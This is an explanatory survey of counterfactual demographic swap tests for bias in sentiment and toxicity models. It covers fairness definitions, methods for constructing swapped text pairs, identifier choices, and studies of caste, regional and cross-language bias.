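# Swapping demographic groups in otherwise identical text as a fairness test for language models in sentiment and toxicity tasks

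## What the test is and what it assumes

A swap test checks whether a language model treats otherwise identical texts differently when they mention different social groups. The tester replaces only the word or phrase that signals a group, then compares the model's sentiment or toxicity results for the two versions. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ran this test on a model they had trained to detect toxic comments. The model scored five sentences, none of them insulting, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the text is more likely to be toxic. "Some people are gay" scored 0.98 and "Some people are straight" scored 0.02. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian".

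The identifier is the part of the text that changes. It can be an identity term, a personal name, a pronoun, a place of origin or a feature of dialect. Two texts that match except for the identifier form a swapped pair. Most of the literature calls this a counterfactual pair, because the second text represents how the first would read if it mentioned another group. A model satisfies invariance if its result stays the same across the pair, within some tolerance.

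### Scores and tasks

A toxicity score usually starts with human raters, who mark comments as toxic or not. A model then learns to predict their marks. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) asked raters to look for "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comments that were likely to drive a reader out of a discussion. The score is then roughly the model's estimate of how likely a comment is to fit that description. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out that toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, because toxicity also includes plain rudeness to a stranger.

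A sentiment score rates how negative or positive a text is, using a number or one of a few labels. A text can be negative without being toxic, as in "My grandmother died on Tuesday." A crude sentiment model can also score a cheerful insult as positive even though it is toxic.

Both scores appear in two kinds of task. In a judging task, the model under test reads a text and labels or scores it, as the toxicity model above did. In a writing task, the model writes new text from a prompt, and a separate classifier, the scorer, rates that text. The dataset *SCOPE* (2026), for instance, holds prompts that are identical except for a phrase such as "black person" or "white person", so a tester can compare the toxicity or stance of a model's replies. For years the usual scorer in toxicity research was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools. In *Bye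 Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard and document how heavily research came to depend on it. The service shuts down on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

A writing task involves two models, one that writes the reply and one that scores it, and either can react to the identifier. If a reply repeats the word "gay" and the scorer reacts to that word as the 2018 model did, the scorer alone may cause the gap in scores.

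### Where the gap comes from

The bias in early toxicity models came largely from their training data. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The team listed 51 identity terms and counted how often each appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. The figures were 0.8% and 0.2% for "homosexual", and 0.3% and 0.06% for "queer". "Heterosexual" was slightly less common in toxic comments (0.02%) than in comments overall (0.03%).

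A short calculation shows how strong a signal this gave the model. In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that rate holds for the whole set, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic is about

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58.$$

More than half of the comments that used the word "gay" were toxic, against roughly 6% of those that used "heterosexual". A model trained to predict labels will make fewer mistakes on such data if it treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity. It could in principle learn to tell insults from plain mentions, but the data contained too few plain mentions to teach it the difference. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which can raise the toxicity score of a four-word test sentence.

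Dixon and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing the data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, almost all harmless, that used the over-represented terms, and they matched the balance of toxic and harmless text at each comment length. They retrained the model and ran it on 77,000 artificial sentences built from templates such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else". The spread in false-alarm rates between terms fell by about 29%. A control model, given the same number of randomly chosen passages, showed a slightly larger spread than before. Overall accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. So the imbalance explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists other possible sources: who is online, the raters' prejudices, and how researchers pick comments for rating.

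These results are for small classifiers that predate current language models, and later audits have mixed findings. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they still often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), by contrast, tested four current large models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups in turn. Among the hateful templates, the choice of group changed the verdict in 0.9% of cases for the most consistent model and 10.5% for the least consistent.

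The typical error had also changed from false alarms to missed hate speech. The models rarely flagged harmless sentences because of the group alone, but two of them missed hateful statements about women markedly more often than the same statements about other groups. One of the two, Hy4 Preview, classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike and the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Word counts in a set of labelled comments do not obviously explain this difference, and Wang and Song do not settle on a cause.

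### Three ideas of fairness

The name "counterfactual" comes from a definition that had nothing to do with text. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, were concerned with decisions about people, such as setting insurance prices or admitting students to law school. A decision is fair to a person, on their definition, if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

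$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a]$$

for every outcome *y* and every other group *a′*. Here *a* is the person's actual value of the protected attribute *A*, such as race, *x* is the value of *X*, everything else on record about the person, and *Ŷ* is the prediction. The subscript on *Ŷ* is the important part. It means: set the attribute to this value, and let everything that depends on it change as well, while the background factors *U*, which the attribute does not influence, stay as they are.

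To work this out, one first infers the background factors from the person's actual record, then sets the attribute to its new value, and finally recomputes the rest of the record and the prediction. This requires a causal model of how the attribute affects the other features, and Kusner and colleagues admit that data alone can never fully confirm such a model.

Group fairness needs no causal model. It compares a statistic, such as the share of people who get a loan or the rate at which a classifier wrongly flags harmless comments, between groups across a whole dataset. But the dataset may contain different material about each group, which can skew the comparison. GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the models Wang and Song tested, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of these errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the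 dataset included for only some of the groups. Once every group appeared in the same sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

A classifier can also have equal error rates and still fail the swap test. Garg and colleagues describe a case where each group happens to appear only in its own kind of context, so the classifier labels every real comment correctly and its error rates are equal. The same classifier may fail every time one group's name is put into the other's context.

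Individual fairness is the rule that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made it precise with the condition

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y),$$

where *d* measures how different two people are for the task at hand, *M* gives each person a distribution over outcomes, and *D* measures how far apart two such distributions are. They proposed it partly because equal group statistics can hide blatant unfairness to individuals. Everything then hangs on *d*. Someone has to decide which differences matter for the task, and Dwork and colleagues wanted that decision to be public and open to dispute.

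The swap test borrows its name from counterfactual fairness, but its form is closer to individual fairness. Garg and colleagues require that

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \leq \varepsilon$$

for a text *x* and every swapped version *x′*, where *f* is the model's score and *ε* the tolerance. (The average of such differences over many pairs is the score gap.) This is the rule of similar treatment with the distance settled in advance: the two texts of a pair count as practically the same. There is no causal model in the formula. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes the general point that counterfactual and individual fairness become indistinguishable once one ignores the links between a person's features.

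### A changed word is not a changed person

An example from Kusner and colleagues shows how much is lost when those links drop out. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than others and have no more accidents. For simplicity, suppose the preference for red cars (*X*) is the sum of group membership (*A*) and aggression (*U*), so *X* = *A* + *U*.

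A pricing formula can pass a swap test without being counterfactually fair, and can be counterfactually fair but fail the test. Suppose an insurer prices by car colour (*X*) alone. The formula passes a swap test on the race field (*A*) because it doesn't use race. It still overcharges the racial group more likely to drive red cars, and it fails counterfactual fairness because a driver of another race would probably have had a different car. A second insurer prices by *X* − *A*, which equals *U*, the aggression that actually predicts accidents. This formula is counterfactually fair, but it fails the swap test because changing the race field while leaving the car red changes the price.

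The group mentioned in a text can also be linked to other details in it. A careful editor turning "Christians go to church" into a sentence about Jews would also change "church" to "synagogue", but a one-word swap produces "Jews go to church". A person's group also shapes dialect, topics, place names and many other features of a text, and a one-word swap leaves these unchanged. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) distinguishes disparities that come from a direct effect of the attribute, from an indirect effect through other features that the attribute influences, and from background characteristics that are only correlated with it. The swap test comes closest to measuring the direct effect and does not capture most of the rest.

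Because the test changes only the words in a text, it avoids a long dispute among philosophers and social scientists over whether it makes sense to imagine a person's race being different while everything else about them stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that imagining this can require an incoherent theory of what race is. Kusner and colleagues think it is legitimate to treat race as a cause, but they interpret experiments that randomise the names on job applications as changing only one aspect of race, the reader's perception of it. Garg and colleagues present their method as an edit to content, not to anyone's identity.

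The test measures how a model responds to a word in a context, but not necessarily how it treats the people who write or read the text. For example, a member of any group could have written "Some people are gay."

### From a changed output to an unfair model

Concluding that a model is unfair because its output changed requires four premises, which published tests often leave implicit. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, object that many bias measures assume an output should not depend on the group in the input, without stating the values behind that requirement.

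1. Only the group changed. The new identifier must differ from the old one in the group it signals and in nothing else that could move the score. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a compound treatment, since a new word also brings its own frequency, associations and fit with the sentence.

2. Both texts deserve the same result. This is a judgement about meaning and about the task, and no measurement of the model can supply it. Where it fails, the pair is an asymmetric pair, and a difference in scores may be correct.

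3. The change exceeds what harmless edits cause. Language models react to rewording in general, so the effect of the swap has to stand out against that of a baseline edit, a rewording that keeps both the meaning and the group. Passing this check leaves the previous premise untouched: Yang and colleagues say plainly that their comparison measures how sensitive a model is to an attribute, and not whether the sensitivity is appropriate.

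4. The change harms someone in this task. The harm may lie in how a system distributes opportunities and penalties or in how it portrays a group, but a score does neither until somebody uses it. Dixon and colleagues for this reason keep "unintended bias", a property of the model, apart from unfairness, a property of its use. They imagine a model that overrates every comment containing the word "gay". On a website that deletes all comments above a threshold, people who want to discuss gay topics lose out. If the site instead uses the scores to decide which comments moderators review first, before publication, those same comments may appear sooner and everyone else has to wait. And if moderators review the comments in groups but publish them all at once, the bias may make no difference to any author.

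## How the swapped texts are made

Whether a swap changes only the group depends on how the tester makes the two texts. Testers can fill blanks in fixed templates, replace listed words in real text, train a model to rewrite text, or tell a general language model to do it. The sentence "The Christian woman told me her church had welcomed her" is tricky to swap because changing "Christian" to "Jewish" leaves a church in the sentence, and changing "woman" to "man" means changing the first "her" to "his" and the second to "him".

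### Fixed templates

A template avoids both problems because its author chooses a sentence without them. The example could be shortened to something like "I talked to a ... woman yesterday", where any religious label fits the blank.

The best-known templates for sentiment are those of the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, wrote eleven of them, including "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The person can be any of 60 words or phrases: 20 first names common among African Americans, 20 common among European Americans, and ten matched pairs such as "my sister" and "my brother". Seven templates also take one of 20 emotion words, and four take none, which gives

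$$7 \times 60 \times 20 + 4 \times 60 = 8{,}640$$

sentences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad read through them and corrected the grammar, for example by putting "her" for "she" where the person was the object.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad then collected scores for these sentences from 219 systems, which 50 teams had entered in a competition to predict how strongly a tweet expresses anger, fear, joy, sadness or positive sentiment. The teams knew the sentences only as a second test set of unknown origin. For the matched phrases, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the scores within each pair of sentences. No first name is the exact counterpart of another, so for names they compared average scores over the whole list.

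Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the systems consistently gave higher scores to one gender, and 76% to 92% consistently gave higher scores to one race. Most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness in sentences with African American names. On sentiment, 29 of 36 systems rated the sentences with European American names as more positive, and four did the opposite. The average gaps were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one gender swap changed a system's score by 0.34.

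On the four emotion tasks, the scores of the systems without a consistent gender gap changed by about 0.04 in an average pair, roughly twice as much as those of the systems with a consistent gap. The changes went in both directions, so they cancelled out. Most of the systems without a consistent gap also did poorly on ordinary tweets.

Although these systems are now outdated, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes the corpus as a frequent test for sentiment and toxicity classifiers. Its weakness is its narrow range. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) counted only 135 distinct words in all 8,640 sentences, which average seven words each. A model can score groups equally on such sentences and still score them differently in the longer, messier text that people write. Small changes to a template's wording can also change the result.

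The list of identifiers can also be too narrow. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, built HolisticBias, a set of 594 descriptors in 13 categories such as ability, nationality and sexual orientation. They started with their own ideas, added related words using software, and asked more than two dozen people, including members of the groups concerned, to correct and extend the list. Combined with 26 templates and a set of nouns, the descriptors produce about 460,000 sentences, such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother."

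The longer list revealed responses that a test of race and gender alone would have missed. When a user mentioned being hard of hearing or being an autistic dad, the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 replied "I'm sorry to hear that." Smith and colleagues also included a few invented words as descriptors to test how a model responds to unfamiliar terms.

### Word lists in real text

To test on realistic language, a tester can take comments or reviews that people actually wrote and replace the identifiers in them. Garg and colleagues define the procedure for a list of identity terms $\mathcal{A}$. For any two terms *a* and *a′*, let $\Phi_{a,a'}(x)$ be the text *x* with every *a* changed to *a′* and every *a′* changed to *a*. The full set of swapped versions is then

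$$\Phi_{\mathcal{A}}(x) = \bigcup_{a \neq a'} \Phi_{a,a'}(x).$$

The program can process thousands of comments in seconds, but it replaces words without regard to what they mean in the sentence, so the example becomes "The Jewish woman told me her church had welcomed her."

The unchanged word "church" is a second clue to the group, so a lower score could be due to "Jewish" or to the odd combination. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, groups related words, swaps them together, and uses a grammar checker and a language model to discard unlikely results. This helps, but someone still has to choose the replacement words. "Christians go to church" could become "Jews go to temple", but only some American Jews normally use "temple" this way. For many others it is the wrong word, and it may also suggest Hindus or Buddhists.

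Swapping more words also makes it easier to change too much. Lohia turns "white man" into "black woman", so if the result changes, it is unclear whether race or gender caused it. The method can also take words that influence the model's output but don't identify a group, and replace them with their opposites. "A polite white man" then becomes "a rude black woman" and keeps its original label. That pair is useless for a sentiment test because "polite" and "rude" should get different scores regardless of whom they describe.

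Another problem is that many identifiers have other meanings. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) describes how a word list can turn a white shirt into "an Asian shirt", or swap the colours of chess pieces. Some developers have therefore left "black" and "white" off their lists, which prevents these errors but also removes two of the most important racial terms from the test.

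Swapping pronouns can cause grammatical errors. English "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so replacing every "her" with the same word turns "her church had welcomed her" into either "his church had welcomed his" or "him church had welcomed him". Changing "he" to "they" can also require changing the verb, which may be several words away.

### A trained rewriting model

Qian and colleagues had people rewrite passages and then trained a model to imitate them. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages from books, Wikipedia, film reviews and other sources. One worker marked the words that referred to a demographic group, another labelled the group, and a third rewrote the passage for a different group while changing as little else as possible. About 70% of the rewrites concerned gender, and the rest were split almost evenly between age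 and race or ethnicity.

The trained model takes a passage, one marked word and a target group, and rewrites every reference to the person the marked word describes. If "woman" is marked in the example and the target is "man", it should return "The Christian man told me his church had welcomed him." The model was not trained to change religion, so it isn't equipped to make the swap from Christian to Jewish.

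The model's rewrites differed from the human ones by an average of 5.2 word edits, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for two rule-based tools, AugLy and TextFlint. In a sentence about a woman kissing "her friends cheek", the model correctly produced "his friends cheek", while AugLy produced "him friends cheek" and TextFlint changed nothing. The model can also use context to determine whether "black" refers to a person, which a word list can't do.

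Qian and colleagues also used the rewrites to test fairness. RoBERTa, a language model widely used at the time, changed its sentiment label on 2.55% of film-review sentences after the swap. When they trained it for the task on rewritten reviews, the figure fell to 1.02%.

### Language models told to rewrite

General language models can rewrite text for any group the tester names, without special training. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) gave LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, harmless comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. They used instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". A model told to make the example here not about Christians might write "The Jewish woman told me her synagogue had welcomed her", which is a clean swap. It might also write "The woman told me her neighbours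 had welcomed her", which removes the group instead of replacing it.

LaMDA did both, and sometimes changed the topic altogether, as when it turned "Some people are born transgender" into "Some people are born left-handed". It wrote up to 16 versions of each comment. Software discarded those that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group, then selected the best of the rest.

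Three of the researchers then rated the results for 200 comments about Islam without knowing which method had produced them. They compared LaMDA's rewrites with those made by deleting the identifiers, by replacing them with Christian terms from a word list, and by using Polyjuice, an earlier rewriting model. A usable rewrite had to be fluent, contain no reference to Islam, deserve the same toxicity label as the original and stay reasonably close to it in meaning.

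| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Word list | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

The word list clearly did best, but mainly because Islamic terms have convenient Christian counterparts. On comments about Jews, transgender people and other sexual minorities, its success rate fell to between 35% and 50%, about the same as LaMDA's, though Fryer and colleagues tried the list on only 20 comments per topic. For instance, the list changed "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes", which still brings transgender people to mind because writers rarely specify that an athlete is cisgender. LaMDA's failures were partly due to how its versions were ranked, since in half of the cases where the top-ranked version failed, a lower-ranked one looked plausible.

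The choice of method also changed the measured bias. Among the usable pairs about Islam, Perspective API's toxicity score fell by an average of 0.08 when the word list replaced the Islamic terms, 0.15 when LaMDA rewrote the comment, and 0.17 when the terms were deleted. The results differ partly because the word list compares Islam with Christianity, while deletion compares it with no religion. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier scored any mention of religion as somewhat toxic, which a swap between two religions would hide.

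Kardkovács and colleagues had language models write the original sentences as well. In their system, BTC-SAM, the tester supplies only a type of bias and a list of groups. The model, either GPT-3.5 or the small Llama 3 8B, generates stereotypes about each group, writes sentences based on them, produces the swapped versions and then paraphrases everything for variety. By default, 78% to 93% of the sentences were positive, so the researchers told the model to add negative ones.

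The sentences average 22 words, three times as many as in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Across 14 sentiment models, the score gap exceeded 0.2 in 11.2% of the race tests and 5.8% of the gender tests, compared with 7.2% and 4.7% for the older corpus. Kardkovács and colleagues take a higher rate as a sign of a better test set. But badly made pairs also raise the rate, so a higher rate alone isn't enough evidence that the new sentences detect more bias.

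*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompts on 2,649 Dutch posts. One let the model choose the replacement terms, and the other supplied a list of Dutch terms for social groups. Letting the model choose gave more natural results. It kept "coming out as a woman" within the category of gender, while the list led to "coming out as young". With the list, the model also took the idiom *iemand zwart maken* (literally "to make someone black", meaning to discredit someone) literally and changed it to "make someone white".

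When the model was free to choose which words to replace, it made the opposite error and changed words that were not identifiers. In one post, it changed "red, black and green", the colours of a football club, to "student, teacher and principal". The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the list, because the prompt with the list also told the model to change other words in the sentence. Bauer and colleagues give examples of errors but no error rates, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

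Two older methods were also tried. One used a dictionary to swap nouns for nouns and adjectives for adjectives, and it turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". The other tried every term on the list and kept a swap if the language model GPT-2 gave the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. This method accepted "coming out as young" and many errors in Dutch adjective endings.

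Yet the more natural pairs did not make better training data. Bauer and colleagues trained a Dutch hate-speech classifier on each set. Its average gap on short test sentences fell from 0.24 to 0.10 with the GPT-2 filter, 0.13 with free rewriting, 0.14 with the dictionary and 0.16 with the list prompt. The filtered set was also more than three times as large as the freely rewritten one, which may explain why it reduced the gap most. On the toxic test sentences alone, the gap grew with every method.

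### Identity terms, names and pronouns

The choice of identifier matters as much as the method. An identity term such as "Muslim" or "gay" names the group directly, which leaves little doubt about what the tester changed. But it can sound forced in a text where nobody would normally mention the group. Kardkovács and colleagues give the example of a volleyball coach who admires "the straight player".

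A name fits into almost any sentence, but it signals a group only indirectly and carries other information too. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), four language models rated the names used in a test of racial discrimination, and all four identified the intended race every time. One model also rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower in social status, while another, Qwen, rated none of them that way. Ten human raters judged Black-coded names to be lower in status 56% of the time. No model gave a White-coded name lower status. A gap in scores between "Lakisha" and "Heather" may therefore reflect class as well as race, to a degree that depends on the model. To separate the two, a tester would need names that differ in perceived race but not in perceived status.

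Names can also suggest other things about a person, such as age. "Nancy" and "Roger", both in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, suggest older Americans than "Justin" does. Some names bring a single famous person to mind, and surnames can indicate caste or region. The gender a name suggests can also depend on the country, as with "Andrea", which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) criticises research that treats names as unambiguous signs of gender across languages.

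People who agree on the purpose of a name list may still choose very different names for it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares three published lists of names for Black and White men and women. No name appears in all three lists for any of these groups. Similarly, when Qian and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make "Malcolm" African American, some changed the name, and others left it alone because Malcolm could already be Black.

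Pronouns carry the least information about class or age, and they occur in most texts about people. But pronoun swaps can only test for gender, and they work best between "he" and "she". "They" can refer to a non-binary person, to someone whose gender is unknown, or to several people, so a change in the score after a swap involving it is harder to interpret.

### What human checks found

Even pairs written by people contain many errors. Four experts examined 300 rewrites from Qian and colleagues' dataset, with two experts checking each one. At least one of the two found an incomplete or incorrect swap in 25.7% of the rewrites, and a typo or unnatural wording in 18.0%. In one long passage about a scientist, the person rewriting it changed some pronouns and missed others, which left "In her second year he neglected his medical studies".

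The most common flag, at 44.7%, was a changed fact, as when Queen Victoria became an English King Victor. Such changes would ruin a test of factual knowledge but usually matter little for sentiment. The team also deleted 43 examples in which the swap had created an offensive phrase, such as "cherokee supremacy" from "white supremacy".

Qian and colleagues still judged the data to be of relatively high quality, and a small check gives some support for using their trained model's rewrites in sentiment tests. One expert labelled 25 rewritten examples from each of five language tasks. The original label still fitted all 25 sentiment examples and 116 of the 125 overall. But the test measures changes in the tested model's answer, and a typo or stray pronoun can change that answer even when the correct label stays the same.

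BTC-SAM automatically discards a sentence if the model returns it unchanged when told to swap the group, because the sentence probably contained no identifier. This catches sentences in which "straight" meant "directly", for example. Automatic filtering removed 1,279 test cases, or 17.6%, and two of the researchers then removed another 635 by hand. The errors they describe include a Muslim "Friday school", invented as a counterpart to Sunday school, and Sikhs who celebrate Ramadan. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B and may make fewer such mistakes.

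Some faulty pairs got past both checks. Kardkovács and colleagues list examples that more than one sentiment model failed. In one, a blind student makes "tactile paintings" while an autistic student makes "vibrant paintings". Only "vibrant" is a compliment, so a sentiment model could score the two sentences differently without reacting to either disability.

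## Swapping regions, nationalities, castes and dialects

A swap test can find bias only against the groups on its list, and many widely used lists come from the United States. They include race but not caste, the system in India that ranks people by birth and still affects their schooling, jobs and marriages. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a collection of tests for language models in Indian settings, notes that three standard bias benchmarks all rely on American social categories. Its bias test covers 13 categories, including caste, tribal community, linguistic group and whether a person lives in a city or a village.

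The same category can work differently in different countries. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* that Christians are the majority in much of the West but only 2.3% of India's population. Researchers who treat "Christian" as the default religion in a test would misread its results for India.

### Choosing identifiers for a society

India has no authoritative list of its thousands of castes and no equivalent of the US census data that link names to race, so testers have to find other sources. In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) picked 85 prominent identities (24 castes, 30 regional groups, 12 religions and 19 tribes) and had five sociologists check the topics and stereotypes they paired with these identities. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) reused most of that list and added disability categories from Indian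 law.

For *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people which group each of 140 indirect cues, such as a habit or an item of clothing, brought to mind. They kept the 60 cues on which people largely agreed, none of which was a cue for race.

The wrong list of names can hide a bias. Bhatt and colleagues compared two language models, mBERT and MuRIL, which differ in that MuRIL was trained on far more Indian text. Each model filled in blanks in sentences about named people, and the researchers counted the words it linked to one gender. MuRIL seemed less biased than mBERT when the names were American, but when the researchers used Indian names, they found that MuRIL had learned more gender stereotypes.

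### States, castes and religions in a sentiment model

For their sentiment test, Bhatt and colleagues used words for people from India's states and territories, such as "Kashmiri", along with six religions and seven caste terms. Four of the caste terms are traditional ranks, which from highest to lowest are "Brahmin", "Kshatriya", "Vaishya" and "Shudra". "Dalit" refers to communities that others once treated as untouchable. "SC/ST" (Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes) and "OBC" (Other Backward Classes) are official categories for disadvantaged groups.

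The sentences came from English-language Indian news and magazine articles: 1,050 for caste, 1,200 for religion and 357 for region. Bhatt and colleagues took the same number for each term where they could, so that no group's usual topics would dominate. They then replaced the term in each sentence with the others from its list, so that "Gujarati people love food" became "Kashmiri people love food", and calculated how much each term tended to raise or lower the score.

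The model was a version of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, trained on film reviews to classify sentiment. It was the default sentiment model in software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so people could easily use it without choosing it.

The terms for Mizoram in the north-east and Telangana in the south were among the most negative regional terms, while those for Rajasthan and Gujarat were among the most positive. A companion paper, *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (2022), also lists Andhra Pradesh and Manipur among the states with negative scores. The caste terms "OBC" and "Dalit" lowered the score significantly. The religious terms "Muslim" and "Hindu" also lowered it, while "Jain" and "Christian" raised it.

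Hindus are the large majority in India, so the result for "Hindu" does not fit the idea that the model simply learned the country's social hierarchy. The companion paper mentions only "Muslim". Perhaps both words appeared in the training data mainly in reports of religious conflict, but Bhatt and colleagues did not test for a cause.

They present the shifts as charts without listing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the sizes. The model's documentation, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, gives one indication of scale. The model gave "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, and the same sentence about Afghanistan 0.08. The sentence expresses no opinion, so the country had an unusually large influence. The same swap would probably matter less in a sentence with a clear opinion.

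### Caste and region in later models

Later studies test much larger models on choices, questions and advice, so they can show whether the old associations persist but not how large the sentiment gap would be today.

Nawale and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two versions of a scenario that differed only in the group, and asked which was more plausible. When the scenarios involved crime, such as a man caught picking a tourist's pocket, the models chose the version with a Dalit nearly 70% of the time and the version with a Brahmin less than 35%. In a related test, models had to decide which of two people was responsible for something good or bad. They treated Dalits, Biharis, people from the north-east and members of the larger religions less favourably than average, and Jains and Buddhists more favourably. Bhatt and colleagues found a similar pattern. But a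 forced choice can exaggerate a bias, because even a slight preference may decide the answer every time.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones often avoid stereotypes when a prompt names the group. Vedula and colleagues asked 11 models questions that the text did not give enough information to answer, such as which of two people has trouble remembering things. Their bias score is 0 if a model shows no preference for the stereotype and 1 if the model always picks the stereotype. Among the eight models with freely downloadable weights, the average score was 0.05 when the text named the groups and 0.31 when it only hinted at them, such as by writing "Person A prays namaz" to suggest a Muslim.

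Caste had the highest average for such cues, at 0.60. One example was wearing a *janeu*, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. The three closed models did much better overall, although Claude 4.5 Haiku still scored 0.23 on caste. A test that swaps only the words "Brahmin" and "Dalit" may therefore miss much of the bias. The caste cues are less certain than the others because only ten people in India checked them.

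Caste stereotypes also appear in open-ended answers. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and, when asked who is clever, overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin".

Nair and colleagues used proper swapped pairs, but they tested advice about money. They asked nine models from late 2025 and early 2026 what salary, raise or price a technology worker should expect or ask for, and changed only the worker's or customer's group. Across 39,150 prompts, the answers within a pair differed by 20.2% on average. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average gap, at 8.1%, and Sarvam 105B, which was developed in India, had the largest, at 37.9%.

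Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest gaps, but they also ranked the groups least consistently across prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 had a smaller gap of 12.0% and the most consistent ranking. The average uses absolute differences, so erratic answers raise it even if they hurt no group in particular. A smaller gap could be worse for a Dalit user if it always disadvantages Dalits.

### Sentiment tests in other languages

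In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) worked with native speakers to translate the templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus into Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. One Japanese pair compares "The conversation with that person is annoying" with the same sentence about "that Korean person".

They chose the minorities based on reports by campaign groups, sociological research and census data. The German set, for instance, includes Turkish people. They lacked suitable sources for Chinese, so they tested only gender in that language.

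| Language | Comparison for race or migration | Pairs | Gender pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Minority group and, usually, no group | 2,004 | 3,340 |
| German | Minority group and, usually, no group | 5,236 | 3,200 |
| Spanish | Names associated with migrants and with non-migrants | 6,360 | 4,240 |
| Chinese | None | None | 4,928 |
| English (original corpus) | African American and European American names | 5,760 | 2,880 |

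The Japanese and German pairs usually leave the majority group unnamed, because people in Japan, for example, rarely write "that Japanese person". This keeps the sentences natural but makes the result harder to interpret. If the score falls when "Korean" appears, the cause may be that particular nationality or the mention of any nationality. A third version with another nationality, such as "that French person", would help distinguish the two.

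Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained sentiment models for each language on Amazon reviews rated one to five stars. Some were based on BERT or its smaller version DistilBERT, which had already learned from large amounts of general text, a stage called pretraining. The baseline was a simple classifier without pretraining, based only on which words a review contained.

Overall, the pretrained models were less biased than the baseline in every language, even though pretraining might have brought in prejudices from the wider internet. The baseline's predictions often changed drastically when the minority appeared, from very positive to very negative in German and from neutral to very negative in Japanese. The pretrained models made many smaller changes, and more of them favoured the minority, so the changes partly cancelled out.

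This is partly because the baseline gives each word a fixed weight, so "Korean" pushes the result in the same direction in every sentence, while BERT can use the context. The baseline was also much less accurate, especially in Japanese, where it scored 0.38 on a standard accuracy measure and BERT scored 0.62. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from a better type of model.

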